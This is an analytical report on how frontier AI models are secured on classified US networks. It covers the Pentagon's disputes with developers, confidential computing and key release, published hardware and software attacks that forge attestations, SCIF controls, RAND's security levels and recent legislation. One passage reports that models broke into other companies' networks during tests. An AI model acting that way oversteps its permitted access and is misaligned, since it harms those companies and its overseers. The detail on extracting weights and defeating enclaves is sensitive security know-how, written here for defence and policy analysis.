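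OpenAI's February post is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep refusals to a minimum. In it, the company said it would not supply "guardrails off" models and was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. The promise might still be compatible with the red lines, depending on which refusals the parties meant. An intelligence analyst has good reason to complain about a model that will not summarise a report on explosives, but a model that refuses less often in general may also accept more requests that it should refuse.

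### Google and xAI

Much less is known about the terms for Google and xAI. The Pentagon made follow-up agreements with both companies for classified networks after its break with Anthropic, but The Intercept had not obtained them as of September.

Hegseth's instructions suggest what those agreements contain. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every AI services contract. In February he told Anthropic's leaders that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to an undisputed account cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He was negotiating at the time and may have exaggerated.

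What Google can see and change also depends on whether it operates the machines. Where its own staff run the air-gapped cloud, they may be able to read logs and change filters that Anthropic could not access, even if Google's contract gives it no say over how the military uses Gemini.

### Developer control as the danger

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military cannot plan around a tool whose supplier may find a lawful order unacceptable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say in who runs Anthropic.

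Even without a kill switch, a developer can limit what its model does after deployment, because it chooses before delivery what the model will refuse. The buyer cannot read those choices in the weights. The model might work on a hundred practice missions in testing and then refuse to continue during a real one, and replacing it could take weeks.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the department knew about the limits and accepted them for two years. In that time it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and identified no supply chain risk. It could also have changed supplier through ordinary purchasing, and Amodei had offered to help with the change.

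OpenAI's agreement is another problem for the Pentagon. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department let OpenAI update classifiers on a live system in the same week that it condemned another developer for a power that developer did not have. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI was less likely to interfere because it had accepted "all lawful purposes." That is a reason to trust OpenAI's intentions, but a classifier can still block a lawful request by mistake.

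### The absence of developer control as the danger

Other people worry that developers can see too little, because the models are unreliable. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A developer normally adds to that knowledge by watching what goes wrong in use, but it cannot do so on a classified network, where mistakes may kill people. Journalists and most courts cannot see how the models are used there either, so officials could break a contractual limit for years before anyone outside the government found out.

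The models can also cause harm without anyone misusing them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. If a model did something similar inside a classified system, the developer's staff would be the most likely to recognise the behaviour, but they have no access to the logs.

Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that inspectors general, congressional committees and military lawyers can also provide oversight. These officials can see classified material and have legal duties that a company does not. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has a different objection to oversight by developers. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and she wants independent assessment instead. But an inspector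 general needs technical staff and usable logs to do this work, and it is not publicly known whether any has examined the risk scores that Claude Gov records.

Giving developers more access could also make the systems less secure. A permanent connection that let OpenAI or Anthropic read prompts would give spies a way to reach classified documents through the company's network. If it carried traffic in both directions, it could also be used to steal the weights. Having cleared employees work inside the facility avoids that risk, but each of them is another person with access to the system.

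## Encrypting weights against the operator of the machines

If a host can read a model's weights, little except its contract stops it from copying them. A developer that wants more protection can try to deliver the model in a form that the host can run but not read. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which sells hardware for this purpose, writes that the biggest risk for companies that supply proprietary models is theft of the weights by the owner of the infrastructure.

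### Why the weights have to be decrypted

A developer can encrypt the weights both in transit to the host and on its disks. Someone who copies the files from storage then can't read the weights without the key.

To run the model, however, the chips have to use the unencrypted weights, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. The server therefore needs the key to decrypt the weights before it can answer a prompt. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can then read the weights in memory.

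*CloakLM* (2026) describes how easy the weights are to find at this point. The software that runs the model loads them into large continuous blocks of memory on the GPUs (graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic), leaves them there, and reads them in a predictable order. The weights are normally also unencrypted as they travel from the main processor to the GPUs.

### The protected area

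Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a computer is using it. Most cloud servers run a hypervisor, a program that divides one machine into several virtual machines and can normally read all of their memory. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.

NVIDIA extended this protection to its Hopper GPUs and the Blackwell GPUs that succeeded them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how it works. When the system starts, the GPU and the software in the protected virtual machine agree on a key and use it to encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU also disables its debugging port and performance counters, because either could reveal what it is computing. Technicians who manage the server remotely can see only basic information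 about the GPU's health.

A large model runs on several GPUs, which exchange data over a link called NVLink. Hopper GPUs leave this link unencrypted, but Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the weights on Blackwell are protected on the main processor, in GPU memory and on the links between the chips.

One protected virtual machine can use at most eight GPUs. If each GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, eight are too few to hold the 1.05-terabyte example model. The developer would then have to compress the model, use GPUs with more memory, or connect several protected virtual machines and encrypt the traffic between them.

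Nertney and Mandakolathur also specify an Intel or AMD main processor. Venado at Los Alamos has NVIDIA's Grace processors instead, so it probably does not protect OpenAI's o3 weights in this way.

### Attestation and the release of the key

Encrypted memory does not protect the weights if the host can start a modified program inside it that copies them out. The developer therefore needs to know what software is running before the machine receives the decryption key.

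In measured boot, each stage of a machine's startup computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it, and the hardware records the result. The chip then signs a report of these measurements, called an attestation, with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference design presents it as a way for frontier developers to install models on customers' premises. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure:

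1. The developer builds and signs an image of the virtual machine, which contains all its software, and encrypts the weights. It puts the key in a key manager on the customer's premises, along with a policy that specifies which software and hardware may receive it.
2. The host sets up the hardware and starts the image.
3. A verification service sends the virtual machine a new random number. The machine returns signed reports from the processor and the GPU that include this number, so nobody can reuse an old report.
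4. The service compares the reports with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware (the software built into the hardware), disabled security features and revoked certificates.
5. If everything matches, the key manager sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept prompts.

Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer relies on the host to keep the machines running but does not let the host or the customer see the weights, the key or the decrypted memory. The developer does not see the customer's prompts. If this works, the host cannot copy the weights, retrain the model or record its activations, even though it owns the machines.

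The GPU's protection depends on the main processor's. Intel notes that the protected environment on the processor establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data sent to it. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose a model running on an NVIDIA GPU.

Outsiders also have trouble checking NVIDIA's part of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs how it works from scattered sources because NVIDIA has not published full specifications. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the same technology, calls it proprietary and difficult to inspect.

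### What stays exposed

The application people use to reach the model still handles their prompts as plain text and may log them, which an agency may want for its own oversight. The host can also see when messages pass and how long they are. The *Security Model* published by Cohere, a Canadian developer that offers encrypted hosting for its models, lists both among the remaining risks, along with attacks that measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

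Those measurements can reveal something about the weights because a chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes. *Kraken* (2026) reports a proof of concept that detected emissions related to a language model's weights at a distance from an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. This falls far short of recovering a trillion numbers in a data centre full of other machines. But *Kraken* points out that when an organisation adds an adapter to an open model, a thief needs to extract only the adapter, because he can download the rest. An agency that trains such an adapter on classified documents would have to consider this risk.

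NVIDIA's threat model also excludes a malicious image from the developer and flaws in the software that runs the model. An intelligence agency would have reason to worry about both, because it would be running an outside company's sealed virtual machine on a classified network, and its administrators could not look inside. If they added their usual monitoring software, the image's measurements would change and the key manager would withhold the key. NVIDIA suggests that customers with high security needs may want to review the source code or have a third party audit it. The agency can still control the virtual machine's connections, and the air gap prevents it from sending anything back to the developer.

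### Keys behind an air gap

On a connected system, the developer can keep the key on its own server and refuse to release it the next time the model starts. An air-gapped system cannot reach that server, so someone has to deliver the key and store it locally.

Attestation also depends on outside data. The verification service needs a list of approved GPU firmware and a list of the certificates NVIDIA has revoked. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* tells operators of air-gapped systems to store the firmware data in advance. NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, which keeps both kinds of data on the customer's premises, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

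These local lists can go out of date. Until someone brings in a new one, the service will accept a chip or firmware version that NVIDIA has since revoked. A host that wanted to exploit a known flaw could delay the update. The developer could set its policy to reject any list more than 30 days old, but then a late delivery would stop the model from starting.

The developer cannot revoke its copy remotely either. It would need someone on site to delete the key, and even then a running model would continue until the machine restarted. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the keys that protect the virtual machine and GPU memory disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. Cutting the power therefore makes the decrypted weights unreadable, but the encrypted file remains on the disk and its key remains in the key manager.

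The developer could use a key that expires after three months, so the host would lose access to the weights unless the developer sent a new one. This only works if the host can't set the clock back, and on an isolated network the host normally runs the clocks. The software inside the virtual machine would also have to check the date while it runs, or the host could keep using the weights after the key expires by never restarting the machine.

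An expiring key would let the developer shut down a deployed model, a power the Pentagon wrongly accused Anthropic of having. After that dispute, the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept such a key. A key that lasted for years might be less objectionable, but a thief could also use it for years.

A hardware key module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and can erase them if someone opens it. The module makes a key hard to copy but releases it to any machine that meets its release policy, so anyone who can change the policy can get the key. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its design does not cover. In that design the developer controls the policy, but on a classified network the developer would need cleared staff or the host's help to change it. The developer and the host could also set up the module so that any policy change requires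 one person from each side.

The developer could instead have a cleared employee keep the key on a separate device and bring it whenever the model starts. The agency could not restart the model without that person, and the developer would know about every restart. This might suit one laboratory with a few planned restarts a year, but it would be impractical for a cloud region where servers fail at night, or for a unit in the field. The employee could also be bribed or copy the key.

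Whichever method the developer chooses, encryption would make removal much easier. If every stored copy stayed encrypted and the key never left its module, wiping that one key would make even forgotten backups and caches useless. But the security scan at the border of a classified network normally needs decrypted files. To avoid leaving a readable copy there, the host would have to let the package in unscanned or move the scan inside the protected area.

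### What Google and Anthropic have disclosed

Google's on-premises version of Gemini is the closest public example of this approach. Google Cloud says it worked with NVIDIA to bring Gemini to customers' own Blackwell systems with confidential computing. NVIDIA says this "dual-layer protection" stops anyone else from viewing the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, and lets the model's owner prevent unauthorised access or tampering. By April 2026, Google Cloud had also begun a preview of its Flash models on Blackwell for connected systems.

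Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, announced in 2026 that it would supply Gemini on a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs and confidential computing. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) adds in its headline that the model will "vanish when you pull the plug". Only the decrypted weights in memory can vanish, since an air-gapped server cannot download the model again and so presumably needs an encrypted copy on site.

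Google does not appear to have published who holds the key at an air-gapped site, how long the key lasts or who can change the release policy. It is also unclear whether the versions authorised for US classified work use confidential computing. Where Google's staff run the machines, the company has less need to hide the weights from the host, but it may still want to hide them from the customer or individual administrators.

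Anthropic's published work is at the research stage. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, released *Confidential Inference Systems*, a white paper on design principles and security risks for running models in protected hardware. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic's announcement of the paper, gives the aims as better security for the company's weights and for its users' data. Anthropic does not seem to have said whether it protected Claude Gov this way.

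### Physical attacks

Server memory sits on removable modules outside the processor. Someone who opens the machine can insert an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot. Researchers published four such attacks between late 2025 and September 2026. The attacks exploited compromises that Intel and AMD made to encrypt large amounts of memory. Identical data can produce identical encrypted text, which lets an attacker recognise patterns. The processor also cannot check whether the data it reads back are current.

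Two of the attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers at between $50 and $1,000. Battering RAM, the cheaper of the two, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and KU Leuven says it requires only limited access to the server's motherboard. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Both worked against SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs, and Battering RAM also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP.

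The WireTap group then attacked the newer DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. They recovered a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to sign false attestations. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running an unprotected program, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it came from another. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system.

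In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an attack, disclosed in September, that requires $159 in parts and one brief visit to install a device. The attacker does the rest through software. The researchers read the memory of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX and forged attestations. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

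| Attack | Equipment | Affected products | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Ability to read and change memory that SGX protects | Intel: out of scope, but a stronger encryption mode on newer chips can help |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | Secrets from SGX, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
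| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope, no fixes planned |
| DDRop | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Contents of protected TDX virtual machines and forged attestations | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

None of these demonstrations involved the weights of a frontier model. But a thief who can forge an attestation can pass off an unprotected machine as an approved one, get the key from the key manager and decrypt the file. He does not need to read a terabyte of weights from the memory modules.

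The vendors' replies amount to telling customers to physically secure the machines. Intel says customers should understand how well the machines they use are physically protected. It recommends the stronger encryption mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that DDRop can still forge attestations when this mode is on. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, no update can fix the memory encryption on its current processors.

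NVIDIA's documents differ on physical attacks. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks", including interposers on memory, as a goal and excluded only "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks without qualification. After DDRop, the broader exclusion is more realistic, since a $159 device that someone can install in minutes is hard to call sophisticated.

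Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing keys only to specific processors in secure buildings. This would suit a classified region, where the developer could record the identity of each processor at installation. It would also help with a weakness that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues found in how clients connect to attested machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the protocol checks which software a server runs but not where the server is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A list of approved processors would not, however, stop an attack on a listed processor.

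### Attacks through software alone

In 2026, researchers disclosed several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that work without opening the machine. All of them require control of the server, which the host already has.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes StackWarp, a flaw that lets the host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had released fixes for its main server chips in 2025. Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, gave the host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestations. It worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD also issued updates for Fabricked. In September XCA's *Mior* (2026) reported similar results from a new attack on the same part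 of the chip, the internal network that routes data to memory.

These flaws matter for model weights because StackWarp and Fabricked both affect AMD's Zen 5 processors, and NVIDIA tested its reference design on servers with those processors. A developer can require the latest firmware before the key manager releases a key, but on an air-gapped system someone has to bring in the firmware and the updated list of approved versions.

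The signed report of the firmware version may not be reliable either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret AMD's Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys. Someone with that secret could presumably sign a report that a machine with outdated firmware is up to date. NVIDIA's design lists Milan among its supported processors.

### An administrator, a thief and a state

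Confidential computing works best against a curious administrator. It encrypts weights that he could otherwise copy from disk or memory with ordinary tools. To read them, he would have to attack the processor's security, which takes skill and an unpatched flaw. In 2026, a determined administrator with control of the firmware has had several such flaws to choose from.

A thief who briefly enters the building and takes a drive gets only encrypted data. He could install an interposer quickly, but to use it he would also need control of the server's software, through either an accomplice or his own administrator rights. The most dangerous insider is therefore a technician who can both open the servers and log in to them. Even if he obtains the key, he still has to get the encrypted file out, past the guards or through the network.

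This protection can make an attack slower and more expensive for a state that owns the building, but it cannot be relied on to stop one. The state can open its own machines, take as long as it needs and order its staff to help. It can also withhold firmware updates and control the clock that an expiring key depends on. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention compelled access as one way an attacker might get to the hardware. In their attack on Intel TDX, the victim's virtual machine kept running with its attestation unchanged, so a developer that checked the machine afterwards might not find out that anyone had read its memory.

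## What security classified facilities add

Intel and AMD leave it to their customers to keep attackers away from the hardware. Classified facilities already do this well, because governments have spent decades keeping spies away from secret documents. Model weights stored there get the same protection, although the rules were not written with models in mind.

### The controls and the attacks they stop

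US agencies must keep compartmented intelligence inside an accredited Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 and its technical standards set the building requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) summarises the main ones and adapts them to AI data centres. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. If staff store secret material outside locked containers, someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes. This response time gives an intruder little time to pull out a drive or install an interposer, but it does not stop a technician who has a legitimate reason to open the server.

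A SCIF may also need shielding against TEMPEST attacks, which reconstruct data from the signals that electronic equipment gives off. Ordinary data centres rarely have this shielding. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards seldom recommend enough TEMPEST protection outside classified settings.

Vetting makes it harder to recruit or plant an insider. Investigators check an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and they can consult government records that a private employer cannot. RAND asked experts how likely various attackers would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The experts put a leading state's chance of success in a top-priority operation above 80%, whether it tried to bribe an insider or get its own candidate hired. They gave the most capable criminal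 groups a 60% to 80% chance of bribing an insider, but no more than a 20% chance of planting one. Clearances should lower these numbers, though RAND did not estimate by how much.

Network separation prevents anyone from connecting to the server or receiving stolen files from it over the internet. Malware can still arrive on a drive or in an update, and RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among the 38 attack methods it lists.

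Controls on removable media guard against the simplest theft, in which an administrator copies the weights to a portable drive. Administrators of classified systems commonly block unregistered drives, and staff leave their phones outside. Cables are also a risk, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Agencies also record what individual users do on classified computers, and insider-threat teams compare these records with information from managers and personnel files. Information from people is useful because colleagues often notice worrying behaviour first. A Pentagon study that RAND cites found that people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking data.

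Under a two-person rule, an insider needs an accomplice. US rules require two people for nuclear weapons and some cryptographic keys, but generally not for routine administration of classified servers.

Supply-chain checks look for counterfeit or modified parts and untrustworthy suppliers. They probably add less than the other controls, since DISA expects an IL6 cloud to resemble the provider's commercial one closely, so a flaw in a commercial chip or program will often be in the classified region too. RAND recommends auditing the code inside all hardware from its fourth security level upwards, and it names GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap.

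### Which rules bind a cloud company

Most of the rules are addressed to agencies, but a company that runs a classified region has to follow them because an agency will not approve or pay for the service otherwise.

| Rule | What it governs | How it reaches a commercial operator |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 503 | How intelligence agencies accept the risk of a computer system | Through the agency's accreditation of the system |
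| ICD 705 | Construction and accreditation of SCIFs | Through the accreditation of the operator's rooms |
| DISA's cloud security guide | Cloud services for the Pentagon, up to IL6 | Through the provisional authorisation and a standard clause in defence cloud contracts |
| Executive Order 13587 and the National Insider Threat Policy | Agencies' insider-threat programmes | Indirectly |
| National Industrial Security Program rule | Companies with access to classified information | Directly, as a federal regulation |

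User monitoring matters most for guarding against insiders at a cloud company. The federal policy summary in NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, describes monitoring on "government-owned classified computers", but the company usually owns the computers in a classified region. The rule for cleared companies fills much of this gap by requiring them to run their own insider-threat programmes and monitor the users of their classified systems. It applies equally to an integrator such as Palantir or a developer with a facility clearance.

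The rules also depend on the classification level. ICD 705 covers rooms for compartmented intelligence, so a region that handles only Secret data can meet less demanding construction rules. At Los Alamos, OpenAI's weights on Venado fall under the Department of Energy's own security orders rather than DISA's guide.

These rules all exist to protect the government's information, so an operator can comply with all of them without promising the developer anything about the model weights.

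### RAND's scale

The most widely used yardstick for weights is the scale in RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 people from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system reaches a level if it is likely to stop attackers in the matching category:

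- SL1 is for amateurs.
- SL2 is for professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- SL3 is for criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 is for most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than a hundred of them a year.
- SL5 is for most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion.

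RAND lists measures for each security level, and each level includes the measures for the levels below it. It mainly advises keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and requiring those people to use an interface that cannot output all the weights. It also recommends running insider-threat programmes, hiring testers to attack the systems, using confidential computing, and building several layers of defence that would each hold if the others failed. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

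At SL3, RAND would allow no more than 20 people to copy the weights. At SL4, hardware should limit the total data leaving the protected area each year to a small share of the size of the weights. RAND suggests 5%.

RAND's security levels are based on experts' judgements, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is most useful for checking which kinds of attack a facility is still vulnerable to.

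### Classified controls against levels 3 to 5

RAND borrowed several of its measures from government practice. SL4 calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest standard US baseline for unclassified government cloud services, and for an insider-threat programme modelled on the federal government's. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented information. A classified region therefore meets some of the scale's requirements when it opens.

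| Level | What a classified facility normally supplies | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Guarded or locked data centres, background checks, monitoring of users, separation from ordinary customers | An interface that stops authorised users from copying the weights; a limit on who may copy them; approval by several people for each new copy |
| SL4 | Strict cloud controls, a record of everyone who enters, a ban on phones, hardware in its own rooms | A hardware limit on output; confidential computing; special-purpose hardware between the model and its users |
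| SL5 | An isolated network and, at Top Secret, SCIF construction and protection against emanations | Eight independent layers; supervision of everyone who touches the system; purpose-built devices that never release the weights |

RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could isolate weights well enough for SL4, but thought a "more boutique service" might. A classified cloud region is probably the closest available match.

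Because the levels are cumulative, a Top Secret region with a building fit for SL5 could still fail SL3 if its administrators could copy the weight file with ordinary tools. Nearly all the missing measures concern how authorized software and staff handle the file.

### Reading the weights in bulk

Document security depends heavily on deciding who may open which files. An analyst who downloads 10,000 reports on countries she does not cover stands out. But the service that runs a model has to read the entire weight file whenever it starts, so it needs the same access a thief would need. Someone who takes over the service's account or changes its code gets that access.

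Existing controls could restrict this if someone applied them to weights. The IL6 requirements draw on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which leaves many details to each organisation. One control requires two people to approve "organization-defined privileged commands". Another restricts the flow of information according to policies the organisation defines. An agency thinking about documents may list the export of a classified database but leave out the export of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues include weights, and require at least one specially vetted custodian to take part in any operation on them.

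Release procedures have a similar weakness. Before a file moves from a classified network to a less secret one, a reviewer normally checks it for classified information. Weights that nobody has trained further contain none of the government's secrets, so a reviewer might release them as a commercial file, although a cautious one would refuse because he cannot inspect a trillion numbers. The agency could prevent this mistake by barring all weights from leaving without the developer's consent.

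RAND's limit on output would stop most bulk theft over a network, but it would be hard to apply to a popular service. For a model of 1.05 terabytes, a limit of 5% a year allows 52.5 gigabytes of output, or about 1,700 bytes a second. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 400 tokens a second across all users, enough for ten people at once if each answer appears at 40 tokens a second. Compressing the text would let several times as much through, which is still far too little for a network with a million users. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts over such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. An agency with a few dozen weapons researchers could adopt one much more easily than an operator that serves the whole military.

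RAND also says that no outside service should have access to the weights at SL3, and at SL4 it calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access. Read literally, this rules out any host that holds a readable copy. But RAND cannot have meant to exclude cloud companies altogether, because its SL3 measures allow for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data and give AWS GovCloud as an example. The advice makes most sense if the host stores and runs the weights without being able to read them. Developers cannot yet rely on confidential computing to ensure this, so the security of a copy in a classified region depends on the host's honesty and discipline.

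### The effort to reach level 5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, which engineers and security specialists founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. In March 2026 the task force published a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, to which Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief contributed.

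To address bulk reading, the draft places the weights in a "Weight Enclave", a small network inside a larger air-gapped one. Only tested code with a valid signature may run there, and programmers cannot experiment inside it. The enclave's outgoing connection is physically too slow to carry the weights, and anything over the connection's limit has to leave as an encrypted physical delivery. Because the limit is physical, a thief who gained full control of the software inside would still need a way to get the weights out.

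A classified region could contain such an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say the complete standard will build on IL6, and they plan to publish a detailed comparison. They evidently think IL6 needs considerable additions.

Cleared staff and access to counterintelligence are the clearest advantages of a government facility. A private company cannot easily copy them, whereas with enough money it can build walls and shielding itself. The draft uses rules from ICD 705, but the company's own security officer accredits the rooms instead of a government official. It replaces clearances with five tiers of private vetting, which it presents as the strongest feasible version. It leaves open whether this vetting would be enough, and suggests that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

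The draft is version 0.1 and has gaps that more construction would not fix. It leaves open whether anyone can reliably detect documents designed to manipulate a model, and whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from a state. It mainly considers a developer whose models are close to automating AI research on its own network. A copy that thousands of officials use every day needs many more connections than that.

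In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for a faster government effort, with a national programme to reach the top level. Work on the middle of the scale is also under way. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a security framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

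RAND has since applied its method to know-how as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model and define five levels of protection against such theft. A classified host needs very little of this knowledge, because running a model requires the weights and the software that uses them, but not the training data or the methods that produced it.

### What developers promise

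In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that no developer states publicly which of RAND's security levels it has reached. The speaker also said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expected developers to confine them to data centres.

AI developers' safety frameworks include security commitments. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended SL2 to SL4 on RAND's security scale, depending on what a model could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also ties stronger security to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 were meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups, but not a state programme that targeted the company specifically.

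Of the three companies, Anthropic has been the most explicit about copies of its models held by other organisations. When Claude reached classified systems in November 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to document how models above a certain danger threshold would meet its security standard, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. But Anthropic had placed Claude 3 and 3.5 below that threshold, so the requirement did not cover the first classified copies. Anthropic does not seem to have published such a document for Claude Gov.

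A developer would find even a firm commitment hard to keep on someone else's machines. In its own data centre, it can require two approvals for every copy of the weights, but on a classified network it needs the host to do the same and cannot independently check. The contract could require regular reports or an audit by cleared inspectors, but it is not publicly known whether any of the Pentagon's agreements do.

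### What governments require and propose

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres that the military and intelligence agencies could use, and told agencies to make more use of classified computing. NIST responded in 2026 with a draft, Special Publication 800-239, which examines threats to AI data centres and proposes basic remedies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as carrying out the plan's request. The draft is not binding, and NIST's standards do not automatically apply to national security systems, so the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies would have to adopt the draft for their classified regions.

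IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It recommended starting with current best practice and tightening the requirements in phases.

Congress has gone further than the Action Plan by writing weight security into law. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1513 of the act orders the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts. Lawfare reports that these standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* says the standards should help protect against model theft, but the advocacy group lobbied for the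 section and so has reason to stress its value.

Section 1513 is the most promising of these measures for protecting a copy of the weights in a classified region, because a contract clause can bind a commercial host directly. Its effect depends on the standard the Pentagon writes, since one that protects the department from a compromised model would satisfy much of the section's purpose without limiting who can copy a developer's weights. Section 1512 requires a policy on the security of the department's AI systems, with a report due by 31 August 2026, according to the entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

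Section 6601 of the same act directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. It closely resembles an earlier proposal for an NSA "AI security playbook", which members of both parties introduced in the House in June 2025 and in the Senate in November. FedScoop names Todd Young and Mark Kelly as the Senate sponsors. In early 2026, AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) and AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) listed neither bill as enacted, but Congress had already passed much of the bills' substance in section 6601. Guidance helps a developer or host that wants to improve, but does not oblige either to follow it.

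| Measure | What it would do for weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
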